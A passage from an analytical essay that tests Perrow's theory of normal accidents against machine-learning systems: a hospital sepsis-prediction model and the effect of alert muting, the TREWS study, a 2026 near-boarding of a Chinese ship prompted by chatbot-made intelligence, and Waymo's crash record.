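A score of 20 would have set off an alert in Michigan but not at the other three, so a nurse who changed hospitals would have to relearn what the scores mean.

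The model missed 40% of cases because of the threshold the researchers chose. It also cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model could score them. With these patients included, the model warned of about 42% of Michigan's cases (0.70 × 60%).

Correct alerts added slack by giving staff more time, but only in the cases the model caught. These alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before staff first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test.

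In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran an untuned version of the new model on 31,951 hospital stays in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to staff. The model gave six false alerts for every true one when they counted by hospital stay, and 24 when they counted by individual prediction, which is closer to what a nurse experiences.

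Hospitals often mute repeated alerts, which Wong and colleagues recommend to reduce the burden on staff. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this on recorded data from one hospital group and found that muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the model's AUROC for individual predictions from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, and muting then suppresses the later, correctly timed alert. The result is a good example of Perrow's worry about safety devices, because the model and the muting each work as their designers intended but together can suppress a correct warning.

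Neither study measured whether staff could tell when the model was wrong. The nearest figure is in the commentary, which reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the old model's alerts in 2023. Staff could have acknowledged that share whether they were good or bad at spotting errors. Suppose that 120 of every 1,000 alerts are correct and staff acknowledge 130. Those 130 would include all 120 correct alerts if staff were excellent at spotting errors, but only about 16 if they acknowledged alerts at random, in which case they would ignore the other 104.

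TREWS, a different sepsis warning system, has better evidence of benefit. Its developers at Johns Hopkins worked closely with nurses and doctors. In a study of 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjusting for differences between patients. However, patients were not randomly assigned to fast or slow confirmation, and staff may confirm alerts faster on quieter wards, where patients also get better care.

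Sepsis alerts are much more loosely coupled than missile warnings. Staff usually have hours to respond, can examine the patient, and can order a blood test that does not depend on the model. Most of the recorded errors are ordinary misses and false alarms by a single component, which Perrow's theory does not cover. Only the muting problem involves an interaction that a designer might easily overlook, and Tuttle and colleagues did not report that it harmed anyone.

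### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

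Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives a fuller summary of CNN's account. An analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake.

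CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is also unclear which checks anyone had applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation. The Pentagon did not comment. Because so little is confirmed, the case is more useful for understanding how such an error can spread than for estimating how often this happens.

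The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A reader who sees a chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen can recognize it as one and might think to check it. Once the same claim was in the standard format, readers had no visible reason to treat it differently from a report that an analyst had written from the original sources. Similarly, in November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live screens looking like a real one. Labeling the statements that came from a chatbot would have made the fault easier to find.

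Officials found this fault in time, and they had an advantage that missile-warning crews lack. A cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, and commanders could call off the boarding at any point before it began. The press accounts do not give the length of the decision window, but a simple model can show how much it matters. Suppose that somebody examines a report's sources after 12 hours on average, and is equally likely to do so at any moment. The chance of a check within t hours is

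P = 1 − e^(−t/12)

| Decision window | Chance that somebody checks in time |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 98% |
| 12 hours | 63% |
| 1 hour | 8% |
| 10 minutes | 1% |

If the target had been a missile launcher about to move, officials working this way would almost certainly have acted on the false report. The model may overstate the risk, because the officials checked shortly before the operation was due. If they review the sources before every boarding, a shorter window would do no harm until it left too little time for the review. This is a reason to require the check instead of hoping that somebody has time for it.

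By Perrow's criteria, this near miss would not have become a normal accident. Several things went wrong, but in sequence, as each person passed on the previous error. The failure was also foreseeable, since chatbots are well known to give false answers. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching them. Officials understood the problem once they examined the report. The incident supports the more modest claim that AI can put a mistake into a trusted form faster than an organisation checks it.

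### What a thin record can mean

None of these cases clearly meets all of Perrow's criteria, and none comes from an air-defence or missile-warning system. Machine learning may rarely cause the kind of accident Perrow described. Other possible explanations are that few warning systems that use machine learning are in service, that their owners keep failures secret, or that nobody records the information needed to identify such accidents.

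The number of deployments matters because a short record is compatible with a wide range of failure rates. If American officers had called threat assessment conferences as often as they did in 1979 and early 1980, they would have called about three since the Space Force accepted its new satellite software in September 2025. Three correct judgments would not rule out a system that misleads its crew more than half the time, because a system with a 63% failure rate would still produce three successes in a row about 5% of the time. Cho and Lee's display for nuclear control rooms has no operating record.

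Waymo reports no crash with a serious injury in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about ten. If its cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of such a result would be about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Concealment is also implausible, because the company must report every crash in which anyone is said to have been hurt. This is the best evidence in any of these records that a learned system can be very safe in service. The evidence does not apply easily to missile warning, because a car can usually slow down when its software is uncertain, and it drives on the same kinds of road thousands of times a day.

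Waymo must report physical contact, but even this strict rule misses most cases of a car illegally passing a stopped school bus, because the car usually touches nothing. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 of these violations. Raw crash totals can also make the cars seem more dangerous than they are. The Los Angeles Times counted 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but the company had put many more cars on the road. In 82 of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, the Waymo was standing still.

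Secrecy is the most likely explanation for part of the military record. The public learned about the Chinese ship because four people spoke to a journalist, and learned many details of the 1979 and 1980 alarms because the government later declassified documents. Faults in today's warning systems could remain unknown for just as long. Secrecy also hides successes, because if a crew recognised a classifier's mistake within 20 seconds and carried on, the armed forces would have no more reason to publish that than to publish a failure.

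The most serious gap in all these records is that they do not show how often the people on duty diagnosed the software's errors. Researchers can establish exactly when the software was wrong, because Uber's data contain every label its software gave the pedestrian and the hospitals' data contain a score for each patient every 15 minutes. Hospitals could easily start to collect the missing information. When dismissing an alert, a nurse could indicate on the screen whether the patient looks well, a reading is wrong or the reason for the alert is unclear, and the system could record the time of the answer. Researchers could then compare the answers with what happened to the patient.
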